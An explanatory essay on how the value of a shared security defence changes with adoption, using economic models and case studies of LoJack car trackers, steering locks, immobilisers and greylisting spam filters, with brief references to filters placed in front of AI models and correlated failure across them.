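# How the Value of a Shared Defence Changes as More Deployers Adopt It

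## How a defence's value can depend on how many use it

A shared defence is a protective measure that many people or organisations use independently, such as a make of car lock, a spam filter, or a filter that several companies put in front of an AI model. Its value to each user can depend on how many others use it. Wide use can improve a defence, because its users pool what they learn about attacks, but it can also weaken it, because attackers will make an effort to defeat something everybody relies on. Economists studied this question for burglary before anyone studied it for computers. *Economics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, dates the start of security economics as a separate field to a workshop at Berkeley in June 2002.

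From here on, a deployer is an organisation that runs a system, such as an AI model, and chooses how to defend it. An adopter is a deployer or a person who uses the defence in question.

### Private benefit and total benefit

Take one deployer, and suppose that k others already use some defence. Write U(k) for the loss this deployer can expect in a year if it goes undefended, and D(k) for the loss it can expect with the defence. The private benefit is the difference:

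b(k) = U(k) − D(k)

When one more deployer adopts the defence, the private benefit changes by b(k+1) − b(k). If this change is negative, the defence has a negative network effect, meaning that its value to each user falls as the number of users grows. The total benefit is the loss that adopters and non-adopters together avoid, compared with when nobody has the defence.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) defines the private benefit in nearly the same way, as the probability of a loss without protection minus the probability with it, at a given share of adopters. It also separates a "total effect", where one agent's protection helps other adopters, from a "marginal effect", where it strengthens their incentive to adopt. The total effect can occur without the marginal effect.

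In the formula, the private benefit can fall because D rises, meaning the defence has become less effective, or because U falls, meaning it has become safer to go without. A deployer deciding whether to pay for the defence sees the same drop either way, but only the rise in D is bad for the population.

### Why the benefit falls

Displacement is the movement of attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones, and it works only while unprotected targets remain. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, built a model of it. Iron bars on a window do two things for a household. A thief may see them and go elsewhere (the diversion effect), and a thief who breaks in anyway has less time and takes less (the theft reduction effect). A hidden safe does only the latter. Each household spends on precautions x up to the point where the last unit of spending saves exactly one unit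 of loss. For visible precautions that condition is

−p₁(x|x′)·s(x) − p(x)·s′(x) = 1

where s(x) is what a thief takes, p is the chance of a break-in, and p₁ is the rate at which that chance changes when one household adds precautions and the others stay at x′. The first term is diversion. If all households put up bars together, that term vanishes, because the neighbour has bars too. A deterrence term, −p′(x)·s(x), takes its place: theft in general pays less, so thieves do less of it. Shavell proves no general ranking of the two. One household's bars may be almost certain to send a thief next door, while bars on every house might cut theft only by half.

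Suppose that thieves commit 20 burglaries a year among 100 houses, never hitting the same house twice, and that visible locks don't deter any burglaries but send thieves to an unlocked house if there is one. The first household to buy a lock cuts its risk from 20% to zero, but once all 100 houses have locks, everyone's risk is 20% again. The total benefit is zero throughout, because the number of burglaries never changes. The private benefit of a lock rises at first, as the burglaries are concentrated on fewer unlocked houses, and peaks at about 99 percentage points when 80 other households have locks. It then falls to 80 points as burglaries spill back onto locked houses. Even then, a household that removed its lock would raise its own risk from 20% to 100%. Hui-Wen and Png (1994), in *Private Security*, found a similar effect in their analysis of visible precautions: spending on security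 is a strategic complement, which means that one potential victim's spending gives the others reason to spend more. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, conjectures, without a formal derivation, that when there are many defenders, they overspend on computer security that only redirects attackers to somebody else.

Attackers who cannot go elsewhere may try to get through. A workaround is a method that defeats a defence and that its inventor can reuse against everyone who relies on it, as spammers could hope to do with the filtering technique called greylisting. Whether to build one is a business decision. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) puts it in a line:

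value of an attack = (profit per exploit) × (number of users affected) − (cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit)

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers mostly leave little-used software alone. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A program's popularity helps only scalable attacks, and even these must be profitable on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may open the occasional bank account, though finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

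Once a defence is common enough to matter, attackers routinely work around it. According to Anderson's *Economics*, malware writers test their code against all the antivirus products before releasing it, so there is much less reason to buy one. The chapter describes "network effects for bads", using the example of malware that targeted Windows because it ran on the most machines.

Bono gives this adaptation a mathematical form, for a single attacker and a single defender. The chance of a breach is

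q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, a and d are the attacker's and the defender's investments, and s is the quality of the defender's information. The attacker's investment strengthens attacks in general, through h, and makes the defence less effective, through δ, which shrinks as a grows. This second effect is proportional to d, so evasion gains the attacker nothing when no defence is deployed, and gains more as d increases. Bono's d measures one defender's investment, not the number of adopters, so applying the model to adoption is an analogy, though a close one if the same evasion works on every adopter.

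The private benefit also falls when a defence succeeds. In Lelarge's model malware spreads through a random network in which each agent has ten contacts on average. An unprotected agent has a 1% chance of direct infection, and infection crosses to an unprotected neighbour with probability one half. "Strong" protection makes an agent immune. Solving Lelarge's equations for these values gives the following, in units of one agent's certain loss:

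| Share of agents protected | Private benefit | Total benefit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.99 |

At 90% adoption, the protection is almost worthless to the next buyer because an unprotected agent's chance of infection has fallen from near-certainty to only 2%. Everyone is safer, including people who didn't buy the defence. However, this leads to free-riding, which means going without a defence because other people's use of it already lowers the threat. Lelarge proves that for any given price, a planner who counted everybody's losses would choose more adopters than the market delivers, which is an argument for subsidising the defence. If the private benefit has collapsed because of a workaround, deployers instead need one or more new defences. A deployer who looks only at b(k) cannot tell whether the benefit fell because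 of wide adoption or a workaround.

A shared defence can also expose all its adopters to the same flaw. A population in which most members rely on the same system or component is called a monoculture, and the dominance of Windows prompted a long argument for mixing operating systems for this reason. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) extends the concern to AI. If one or a few AI systems defended many organisations, a weakness in their techniques or preferred settings could expose many targets at once. The paper also acknowledges that operators might avoid this simply by instructing the AI to vary what it does. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls this condition "defensive monoculture".

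Wider adoption does not by itself make a defence less valuable to each adopter. If a product has a 1% chance each year of a disabling fault, each adopter faces that 1% risk whether the product has ten customers or ten million, though the fault would disable all of them on the same day. The benefit to each adopter falls only if failing together makes each loss worse, or if the product's popularity leads more people to look for the fault. Losses could be worse, for example, because every firm wants the same repair engineers at once and the usual fallback supplier is down too.

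### Why the benefit rises

Shared learning lowers D. An attack on one adopter leaves traces, and if the others see those traces in time the attack fails against them. Bono works out how much this could be worth within one organisation that has N attack surfaces, that is, N separate places where an intruder might get in. The ratio of the attacker's marginal effectiveness to the defender's, before either has invested, is

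R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the potency of the attacker's AI, δ₀ that of the defender's, γ the degree to which a warning on one surface helps on another, and ρ the degree to which more surfaces thin out the defender's attention. With ρ = 1 and no sharing (γ = 0), ten surfaces multiply the attacker's advantage by ten. Half-strength sharing brings the factor down to 1.8, and full sharing to 1, so that the number of surfaces stops mattering.

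For sharing across organisations, Bono relies on argument rather than the model. Some campaigns show up only when many firms share what they see, so the pool becomes more valuable as more firms contribute. But each firm gets only its own share of the improvement, so it will tend to contribute too little. If only members can see the pool, D falls and the private benefit rises with membership. If the results go to everybody, U falls as well.

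Deterrence, where attackers give up rather than move to another target, has the same ambiguity. If attackers cannot tell who is protected, as with Shavell's hidden safes or the hidden car-recovery device Lojack, adopters and non-adopters both gain. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* set out to estimate these spillovers for Lojack. The total benefit rises, but the private benefit may well shrink. The adopter's advantage grows only if attackers can recognise the defence and have met it often enough to know that trying is a waste of time, which they won't have if it is rare. Even then, determined attackers may not give up. When the prize is large, as for a state attacking infrastructure, Bono expects better detection to push attackers towards simpler and weaker methods without driving them off.

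The clearest case of a rising benefit is a protocol that needs both ends to take part. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, use the example of signed email. Bob has software that checks signatures, and he receives an unsigned message that claims to come from Alice. If Alice signs everything, the message is a forgery and Bob should delete it, but if she has never adopted signing, it may be genuine. Bob usually has no secure way to find out which, so he must either accept unsigned mail and lose most of the system's benefit, or refuse it and cut himself off from everyone who does not sign. Each new adopter reduces the amount of genuine mail he would lose by refusing. Past some tipping point, the benefits of adopting outweigh the drawbacks and adoption continues by itself. Before that point, nobody adopts, although many would gain if they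 adopted together. Fax machines overcame this problem because companies bought them to link their own offices.

Ozment and Schechter assume that one person's adoption never reduces another's benefit. That suits a signature scheme, but for a filter that attackers can study, it excludes the possibility that wider use makes the defence less valuable. A single defence can also show both patterns, with its value rising and then falling as adoption grows. When protection in Lelarge's model is "weak", a protected agent still catches the malware from an infected neighbour with probability 0.1. The private benefit of protection starts at 0.36, because infection is so widespread that even protected agents usually succumb. It rises to about 0.53 when 90% of agents have protection, so early adopters gain from others joining them. It then drops towards 0.01 as the malware runs out of hosts, and the remaining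 agents can free-ride on others' protection.

### An illustration with 100 deployers

This example uses invented numbers to show how a workaround and a mixture of defences interact. Each of 100 deployers loses 1 unit a year unless it has a defence, which is free and stops the whole loss. A workaround costs attackers 30 units to build and lets them take that 1 unit a year from every deployer using the same defence. Attackers build it only if it would bring in more than 30 units within a year.

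When 30 or fewer deployers use the defence, the workaround isn't worth building for attackers. Each adopter keeps a private benefit of 1, so the total benefit equals the number of adopters. When a 31st deployer joins, attackers build the workaround and all 31 lose their protection. The last deployer gains nothing and eliminates the benefit to the other 30, even though its decision to join doesn't look careless. If all 100 deployers rely on this one defence, the total benefit is zero.

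If the 100 deployers now split evenly among four unrelated defences, 25 use each one. A workaround for any one defence costs 30 and brings in 25, so attackers build none, and all 100 deployers keep their unit. The protection comes entirely from each group being too small to repay the cost of a workaround, since no single defence is stronger than before.

This protection depends on the four defences being unrelated. If one workaround defeats two of them, it brings in 50 units for the same 30, and only the other 50 users stay protected. The four brands would then amount to three groups, one of them well over the limit.

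The limit of 30 also depends on how long a workaround lasts and how much it costs to build. If a workaround lasts two years, attackers break even at 15 adopters, so all four groups of 25 become profitable to attack. The same happens if the cost of building one drops from 30 units to 20, and keeping all 100 deployers safe then takes at least five unrelated defences. A mix of defences that is diverse enough today may therefore fail when attackers' tools get cheaper, even if every deployer keeps the same defence.

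### Correlated failure

In practice "unrelated" is a matter of degree, and the usual measure is correlation. Failures are correlated when systems fail on the same occasions more often than chance would produce. For two systems that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation r, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each system scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it works. Each score then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two is P(both fail) − p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

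If each system fails 10% of the time (p = 0.1) and their failures are uncorrelated (r = 0), both fail together 1% of the time. With r = 0.5, this rises to 5.5%. With r = 1, it is 10%, and the second system adds no protection. Correlation also matters when the systems are more reliable. If each fails only 1% of the time, the joint failure rate would be 0.01% under independence, but it is about 0.5% at r = 0.5, fifty times as high.

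*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls independence "the resource that defence in depth spends". Defence in depth means stacking several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same idea to argue that research should often favour a safety technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails when they do. The formula supports this. At r = 0.5, a system that fails 10% of the time and an equally reliable backup fail together 5.5% of the time. With a fully independent backup that fails 20% of the time, that figure drops to 2%.

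A correlation describes how often two systems fail together on a given set of inputs, but attackers choose their inputs and need only one that works on many systems, however rare such inputs may be. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore takes the smallest number of distinct inputs that would compromise a chosen fraction of a pool of AI models and divides it by the number of models in the pool.

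## Car theft trackers and visible steering locks

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. The Club is a visible metal bar that locks the steering wheel. A thief who sees a Club can try the next car, but nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has LoJack. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*, Schneier quotes Yale professor Barry Nalebuff, who holds that "The Club doesn't reduce crime" and protects one car at the expense of another.

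LoJack owners might like a warning sticker, which would make the tracker a visible deterrent, much like the Club steering lock. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Lojack as a collective good* (2004) recalled asking a car dealer for a sticker, and the dealer replied that thieves who knew about the tracker would tear the car apart to find it. Without stickers, thieves are as likely to steal a car with LoJack as the same car without it, and any fall in theft benefits all car owners.

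### LoJack in American cities

LoJack works only with the cooperation of local police, so the company entered one market at a time. It began in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and served 12 by the end of 1994. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used this staggered arrival to estimate the tracker's effect in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. Levitt explains in *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System* that the company gave them its confidential market-share figures.

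American crime rates were changing quickly in those years, so comparing each city before and after LoJack would have been misleading. Ayres and Levitt used cities that did not yet have the tracker to see how theft was changing elsewhere, and also collected data on local economies, policing and the age of the population. Theft rates could also affect how many people bought trackers. *Property Is Theft*, a column about the study, points out that people buy more security equipment when theft is high, and that regulators behave differently then too. If people buy the most trackers where theft is highest, trackers can look less effective than they are.

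Ayres and Levitt found that rates of other crimes hardly changed as car theft fell. If better policing or a stronger economy had caused the fall, burglary and robbery should have fallen too. The finding also counts against the idea that car thieves switched to burglary.

Car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and more modestly in the rest of the state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the working paper, reports declines of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These figures include declines from all causes. The summary also reports that LoJack itself prevented one theft a year for every three units installed in central cities.

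Other accounts of the study give the effect per percentage point of adoption, and they imply a larger effect than one theft prevented per three trackers. *Property Is Theft* reports a fall of 20% or more for a "1 percent increase in Lojack sales", which presumably means one more car in every hundred. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013), a study of LoJack in Mexico, cites a 60% fall at 2% coverage. The cities with LoJack averaged about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents, or 36 per 1,000 cars if there was one car for every two residents. One point of coverage puts trackers in 10 of those 1,000 cars, which at one theft prevented per three trackers means 3.3 fewer thefts, a fall of about 9%. The effect is large on any of these figures, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

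### Who gets the benefit

Ayres and Levitt estimate that the people who install LoJack receive less than 10% of its total benefit. What an owner gains is a smaller loss after a theft. According to NBER, police recover 95% of stolen cars that have LoJack and roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and the average loss is about $1,000 with the tracker and $4,000 without. If q(k) is the yearly chance that thieves take any given car when k other cars have trackers, the private benefit to an uninsured owner is

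b(k) = q(k) × ($4,000 − $1,000) = $3,000 × q(k)

With 36 thefts per 1,000 cars, the owner's benefit, b, is $108 a year. The tracker also prevents a third of a theft, which saves other people about $1,330. The owner's share of the total benefit is therefore 7.5%, in line with the published estimate. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) also cites a benefit to others of over $1,300 a year per device, and gives an installation price of $695. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in the high-crime areas they studied, the benefit to society of one more LoJack has been as much as 15 times its cost.

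In the formula, adoption by others also reduces the private benefit, b. If enough people install trackers to halve car theft, b falls from $108 to $54, although the device works just as well. This encourages free-riding. Insurance reduces the owner's incentive further, because the insurer bears most of the loss. The insurer has little reason to make up the difference with a discount, since a company with 10% of the market gets only about 10% of the savings from fewer thefts.

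### How 2% of cars could make a difference

Dealers fitted LoJack mainly to new cars, so it spread slowly. Five years after it entered a market, only about 2% of cars had it. A person who steals one car for a joyride can ignore a risk that small, but someone who steals cars for a living cannot. If a share c of cars have trackers, a thief who takes n cars at random has a chance of 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ of taking at least one with a tracker:

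| Share of cars with LoJack | Thief steals 1 car | Thief steals 50 cars | Thief steals 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 64% | 87% |
| 3% | 3% | 78% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | over 99.9% |

For the thief who steals 100 cars a year, the first percentage point of coverage raises the risk by 63 percentage points, and the third raises it by only 8. If deterrence rises roughly in proportion to this risk, the benefit of one more tracker to everyone else also shrinks quickly as coverage grows.

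However, arrests alone do not easily explain the size of the effect Ayres and Levitt found. According to NBER, the arrest rate for stolen cars with LoJack is three times the rate for those without. At 2% coverage, this raises the average arrest rate for car theft by only 4%, which seems too little to cut theft by a fifth or more. The most likely explanation is that the tracker leads police to "chop shops", garages that take stolen cars apart and sell the parts. LoJack helped break up 53 in Los Angeles alone, and closing one takes away a buyer that many thieves depend on. But we can't work out from the number of closures how many thefts they prevented.

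British evidence gives some reason to be cautious about claims that arrests deter car theft. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a Home Office study, found that the security devices with a proven effect worked by making cars harder to steal. The share of vehicle crimes that police solved changed little while theft rose and fell. The devices were steering locks and electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key, so this is not a direct test of LoJack.

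### Known Ford models in Mexico

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars were likely to have the tracker. Ford had an exclusive agreement with the local LoJack company and installed the device free in certain new models, starting with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001. Three more states followed in 2002, and nine models had LoJack from 2003. The device was still hidden, but Ford's dealers advertised which models had it.

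Gonzalez-Navarro studied the results using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The records include stolen cars that the police later recovered, so a fall in the numbers means that thieves took fewer cars. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for the car's age, the number of cars sold and the trend in each state. The usual comparison, between states with LoJack and states without it, would make the tracker look more effective than it was if thieves moved to the states without it, because theft there would rise.

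Theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, from 247 a year to 128. In states without LoJack, theft of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 cars a year from a base of 42. This displacement offset 18% of the 119 thefts avoided. The increase was concentrated in states within about 320 kilometres of the program, where theft of these models rose by 156%. The estimates for more distant states were too imprecise to show a change.

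With this method, an unrelated change in thefts of these Fords could look like an effect of LoJack. As a check, Gonzalez-Navarro used the most distant states as a comparison group, assuming that the program did not affect them. The estimated fall in theft of protected cars was then 43%, and the estimated displacement did not change.

The estimate of total displacement is much weaker. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in thefts of other car models, but there were so many of these cars that even a small percentage change would matter. In the LoJack states, he estimated 298 fewer thefts of other models a year, with a standard error of 236. The 95% range runs from about 760 fewer thefts to 165 more, so it includes displacement larger than the whole gain of 119. An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), used a different statistical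 model and data up to August 2005. It found a 55% fall in thefts of protected cars, close to the later figure, but concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of those avoided. It is well established that the Fords were protected, but the displaced share could be well above 18%.

### Why the same device had opposite effects

The 2008 paper explains the difference with a simple condition. A thief steals a car if

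B(1 − P) − J·P ≥ C

where B is what a chop shop pays for the car, P is the chance of getting caught or losing the car on the way, J is the cost of going to jail, and C is the effort of stealing it. In American cities LoJack raised P slightly for every car, because any car might have had a tracker. In Mexico it raised P for certain Fords in four states and left it unchanged for all other cars. Fewer stolen Fords in those states also meant fewer stolen parts, so buyers looked elsewhere and B rose for the same models across the state line. A garage that needs Windstar parts has no use for a different make parked on the same street, which may be why the clearest displacement was to the same model in another state.

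Owners in the two settings also had different reasons to adopt LoJack. An American who bought it reduced the risk of theft no more for their own car than for a neighbour's. A Mexican who bought one of the advertised Fords got a car with about half the previous risk, but some of the thefts moved to nearby states. Owners there then had more reason to want LoJack, which is the same complementarity that Hui-Wen and Png found for visible precautions. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that a seller could exploit this by expanding from one region to the next, since each launch increases demand in neighbouring regions.

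Among the advertised Fords, however, the tracker was still a hidden defence, because thieves could not tell which owners had stopped paying for the service. Ford covered the first year, after which owners had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% did. Theft risk was 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second, a difference well within the margin of error. Owners who let the service lapse apparently kept most of the deterrence and lost only the help in recovering the car. Thieves may also not have known that renewal was optional. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that, if the Mexican and American results are comparable, coverage beyond the low single digits adds little deterrence.

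Ford hoped that LoJack would help it sell more cars, but the models with it did not gain market share, and Ford ended the program in 2006 to cut costs. The LoJack company then began selling to any car owner and expanded to every state. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to produce the wider fall in theft seen in the United States.

### When most cars have a lock

Displacement does not always cancel the benefit of a visible defence. Cook and MacDonald cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures, in which crime nearby was about as likely to fall as to rise. Where it rose, the increase was usually smaller than the direct benefit. The amount of displacement depends largely on how many easy targets remain. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in 1961, including those already on the road, and theft dropped sharply. The United States began adding them in 1969, but only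 to new cars, and any effect was too gradual to separate from other trends.

Wide adoption can also make a visible defence more credible. *Property Is Theft* gives this as one reason its writer chose an Acura over a Toyota. Every Acura came with a security system, so thieves would know that its blinking red light was real. On a Toyota, where the system was optional, a thief might suspect a fake and smash the window to find out. Cheap imitations likewise reduce the value of the real device by giving thieves a reason to doubt it.

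Immobilisers offer a better test of what happens as a defence spreads, because they reached most cars over many years. Morgan and colleagues compared seven nations and estimated that immobilisers took 8 to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles. In the five years before that point, the change in vehicle thefts ranged from a 33% fall in England and Wales to a 9% rise in Sweden and Australia. In the five years after it, thefts fell in all seven nations, by 34% to 46%. Australian thefts kept rising until 2001, probably because thieves still had plenty of older cars to choose from. Overall theft fell once unprotected cars became scarce enough, unlike in the example of the 100 houses, where locks only moved burglaries around, however many households had them.

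Vehicle theft in England and Wales started to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an immobiliser, and it fell among unprotected cars too, so immobilisers were not the only cause. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit them with between a quarter and a half of the total decline. Some of the remaining thieves turned to burglary or robbery to get the keys. By 2016, others could buy equipment that defeats immobilisers, although theft rates suggested that few were using it. The price may have put off casual thieves, but Morgan and colleagues' most worrying explanation was that most thieves had not yet heard of the equipment.

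## Greylisting, a spam filter that spammers could learn to defeat

Greylisting is a spam filter that Evan Harris introduced in 2003. Unlike an immobiliser, it has a weakness that anyone can see from a description of it, which is that spammers only have to send each message again to get through. Mail administrators soon predicted that spammers would do this and that greylisting would then stop working.

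### How greylisting works

Before one mail server hands a message to another, it gives the sender's address and the recipient's. A greylisting server looks up both addresses and the IP address of the connecting machine. If the combination is new, it replies with a code for a temporary failure, as an overloaded server might. A proper mail server then queues the message and tries again some minutes later. This time the combination is on record, so the greylisting server accepts the message, and it lets later mail from the same source through without delay. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), the internet standard for the method, recommends accepting retries that arrive between one minute and 24 hours after the first attempt.

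Most spam comes from botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control through malware. A typical spam program tries each address on its list once, even if delivery fails. Greylisting stops such a program without reading the message, so rewording the spam doesn't get it through.

The early results were good. Harris announced the method in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003), a post to the ietf-asrg mailing list for anti-spam researchers, and reported that it was over 97% effective in his own tests. Large sites such as the University of Alberta usually saw mail sessions fall by 50% to 65%, according to OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting*. That figure is lower partly because it covers legitimate mail as well as spam.

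### The forecast and two replies

Harris described greylisting as "resistant to spammer adaptation", but other administrators disagreed. In December 2004, debian-isp's *Is gray-listing a one-shot anti-spam measure?* discussed the view that spammers would rewrite their programs to go through each list twice, with a pause between. A year later Markus Stumpf, quoted in RIPE's *greylisting*, expected that if greylisting became common, spam programs would resend every message after about an hour. Greylisting would then stop working, and servers without it would get all their spam twice. In the notation used earlier, D would rise to meet U, and U would also rise.

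An administrator on a Fedora mailing list reasoned that the more servers use greylisting, the more a spammer gains by learning to retry. In December 2006, Matti Aarnio was trying out greylisting on the server for the Linux kernel mailing lists and could already see some infected machines retrying, though they accounted for less than 10% of all mail. He expected most spammers to learn to retry within 200 days, or by early July 2007, but still thought greylisting worth installing for perhaps three months of less junk.

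One reply to the forecast was that retrying is expensive. White (2005) argued in *Slightly OT* that spam pays only because it costs so little to send. A machine that has to keep retrying delivers fewer messages, so each delivered message costs more.

Russell Coker gave the other reply in the debian-isp discussion. It involved blocklists, which are published lists of IP addresses that send spam. While a spammer waits to retry, the same machine keeps sending to other servers. Some of that spam reaches trap addresses, which exist only to catch spammers, and the machine goes onto a blocklist. When the machine retries, the greylisting server checks the list and refuses the message. Mittelstaedt (2007), in *Greylisting*, believed this was already the real reason greylisting worked. If so, greylisting would keep much of its value even if every spammer learned to retry.

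### Did the delay help blocklists?

John Levine, a consultant who had published a study of greylisting in 2005, used his own mail server's logs to check. The second part of CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works*, from December 2011, breaks down one week in which his server greylisted 10,616 machines:

| What the sending machine did | Share of machines |
|---|---|
| Never retried | 35.8% |
| Retried only within the first minute, too soon to count | 31.5% |
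| Retried successfully | 26.5% |
| Was on a blocklist when it retried | 5.3% |
| Retried successfully and went onto a blocklist later | 0.8% |

Greylisting alone stopped about two thirds of the machines, and blocklists caught another 5.3% at the retry. Levine thought even 5.3% was probably too high, because he could not tell from his logs whether a machine had come back with the same message or a new one, which the server would have greylisted anyway. The machines in the last row generally went onto a blocklist hours or days later, long after any reasonable delay would have ended. He concluded that greylisting worked almost entirely because spam programs did not retry. A reader objected that he had given no timings, and that if most retries came after five minutes, the blocklists had had little time to add the machines.

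A larger count supports the same conclusion. *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam* (Pagani, De Astis and colleagues, 2016) examined 170 days of greylisting records. In 28,556 cases, greylisting stopped the message by itself because the sender never retried. Spamhaus added the sender to its blocklist between the first attempt and the accepted retry in only 31 cases, about one for every 920 that greylisting stopped by itself.

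Longer delays might do better. In *Postgrey experiment at VGER*, a reply to Aarnio, Davis (2006) reported good results from making senders wait 30 minutes, partly because the delay gave blocklists more time to update. But a server does not need greylisting to give them that time. In *Status of Greylisting*, Levine (2022) points out that it could accept the message, hold it for half an hour and check the blocklists again before delivering it.

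### Did spammers learn to retry?

The change Aarnio expected did not happen by his deadline. One study by Sochor found that greylisting stayed equally effective from the start of 2007 to the end of 2008, according to the summary by Pagani and colleagues. The study covered only a few servers.

In *Greylisting Still Works* (November 2011), Levine reported that 68% of the roughly 432,000 machines his server had greylisted over the previous year never retried. In a recent week, only 49% never retried. Levine attributed the difference to the shutdown of several botnets that evidently did not retry, so the share can fall without any spammer learning to retry. These percentages also understate the effect on spammers, because the machines that retried include legitimate servers contacting his for the first time.

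Pagani and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the spam programs themselves. They ran 11 samples from four malware families that together sent 93% of botnet spam in 2014, each on an isolated computer that could send mail only to the researchers' server. They tested greylisting and a simpler trick called nolisting. A domain lists its mail servers in order of priority, and with nolisting the first server does not work but the second does. A legitimate sender that gets no answer from the first goes straight to the second.

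| Malware family | Share of botnet spam in 2014 | Greylisting | Nolisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail (3 samples) | 46.9% | Stopped it | Failed |
| Kelihos (6 samples) | 36.3% | Failed | Stopped it |
| Darkmailer, two versions (2 samples) | 9.8% | Stopped it | Failed |

Greylisting stopped the families behind 57% of botnet spam. Botnets sent 76% of all spam, so greylisting stopped about 43% of the world's spam. Nolisting stopped about 27%, because Kelihos tried only the first mail server on the list. Cutwail went directly to the last server and Darkmailer tried the servers in the correct order, so nolisting didn't stop either.

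Each family could get past one of the defences but not both. A server that used the two together would have stopped all four families, or about 70% of the world's spam. Combining the defences helps more than it would if they failed independently, because each one stopped exactly the programs that defeated the other. These percentages assume that a few samples represent a whole family, and that each family sent the share of spam that the security company Symantec estimated. The result could change quickly, because the writers of any family would need to add only one feature to defeat both defences.

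Pagani and colleagues also varied the greylisting delay, using five seconds, five minutes and six hours. Cutwail and Darkmailer delivered nothing. Kelihos always waited at least five minutes before its first retry, even when five seconds was enough. Five minutes is the default delay in popular greylisting software, so the writers of Kelihos probably designed it around that setting. A longer delay did not stop Kelihos, which kept retrying and got its messages through the six-hour delay too, some of them about a day after the first attempt.

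Since long delays did not stop Kelihos, Pagani and colleagues recommend a very short one. Levine's figures give some reason for caution, because nearly a third of the machines in his log came back only within the first minute. He set a one-minute minimum because some spam programs send several messages a few seconds apart, and a filter with a five-second delay could count these messages as proper retries.

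### The cost to legitimate mail

Greylisting delays real messages as well as spam. On a department's mail server at the University of Milan, which used a five-minute delay, only half of the greylisted messages that were eventually delivered arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. Pagani and colleagues could not tell how many of these were spam or advertising, so they also sent test messages from ten large webmail services to a server with a six-hour delay. Eight services delivered their messages, but AOL gave up after about half an hour and the Chinese service QQ after less than three and a half hours. Five of the ten, including Gmail, retried from more than one IP address, which can make a greylisting server treat the retry as a new message. Administrators therefore usually exempt the big providers.

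Some of the extra work greylisting creates falls on other people's servers, and it grows with adoption. On the day Harris announced greylisting, a critic in the ietf-asrg discussion asked, "What if everyone does it?" A company the size of AOL might send 500 million messages a day. If everyone it wrote to used greylisting, it would have to send many of them several times and keep them in its queue 1,000 times longer. Harris answered that most of the extra work would come in the first few days, before each server had recorded its regular correspondents.

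### Later measurements

For *Not that Simple* (2022), Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues registered 50 expired domains in 2021 and identified those that still attracted regular spam. They then pointed these domains at differently configured mail servers, changing the configuration each week. Greylisting reduced the volume of spam by 36.9%. Nearly all legitimate mail got through, because only 4 of the 436 email providers in the study failed to retry.

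In 2022, Levine posted new figures from his own server to ietf-smtp, a mailing list for email engineers. Of 21,238 machines the server had recently greylisted, about 40% did not retry, and spot checks showed that almost all of these were spam bots. This is lower than the 68% he reported for the year to November 2011. But the mix of senders had also changed, because many home internet providers now block their customers' computers from sending mail directly, so fewer infected machines reach a mail server. The drop therefore does not show how many of the remaining spammers had learned to retry.

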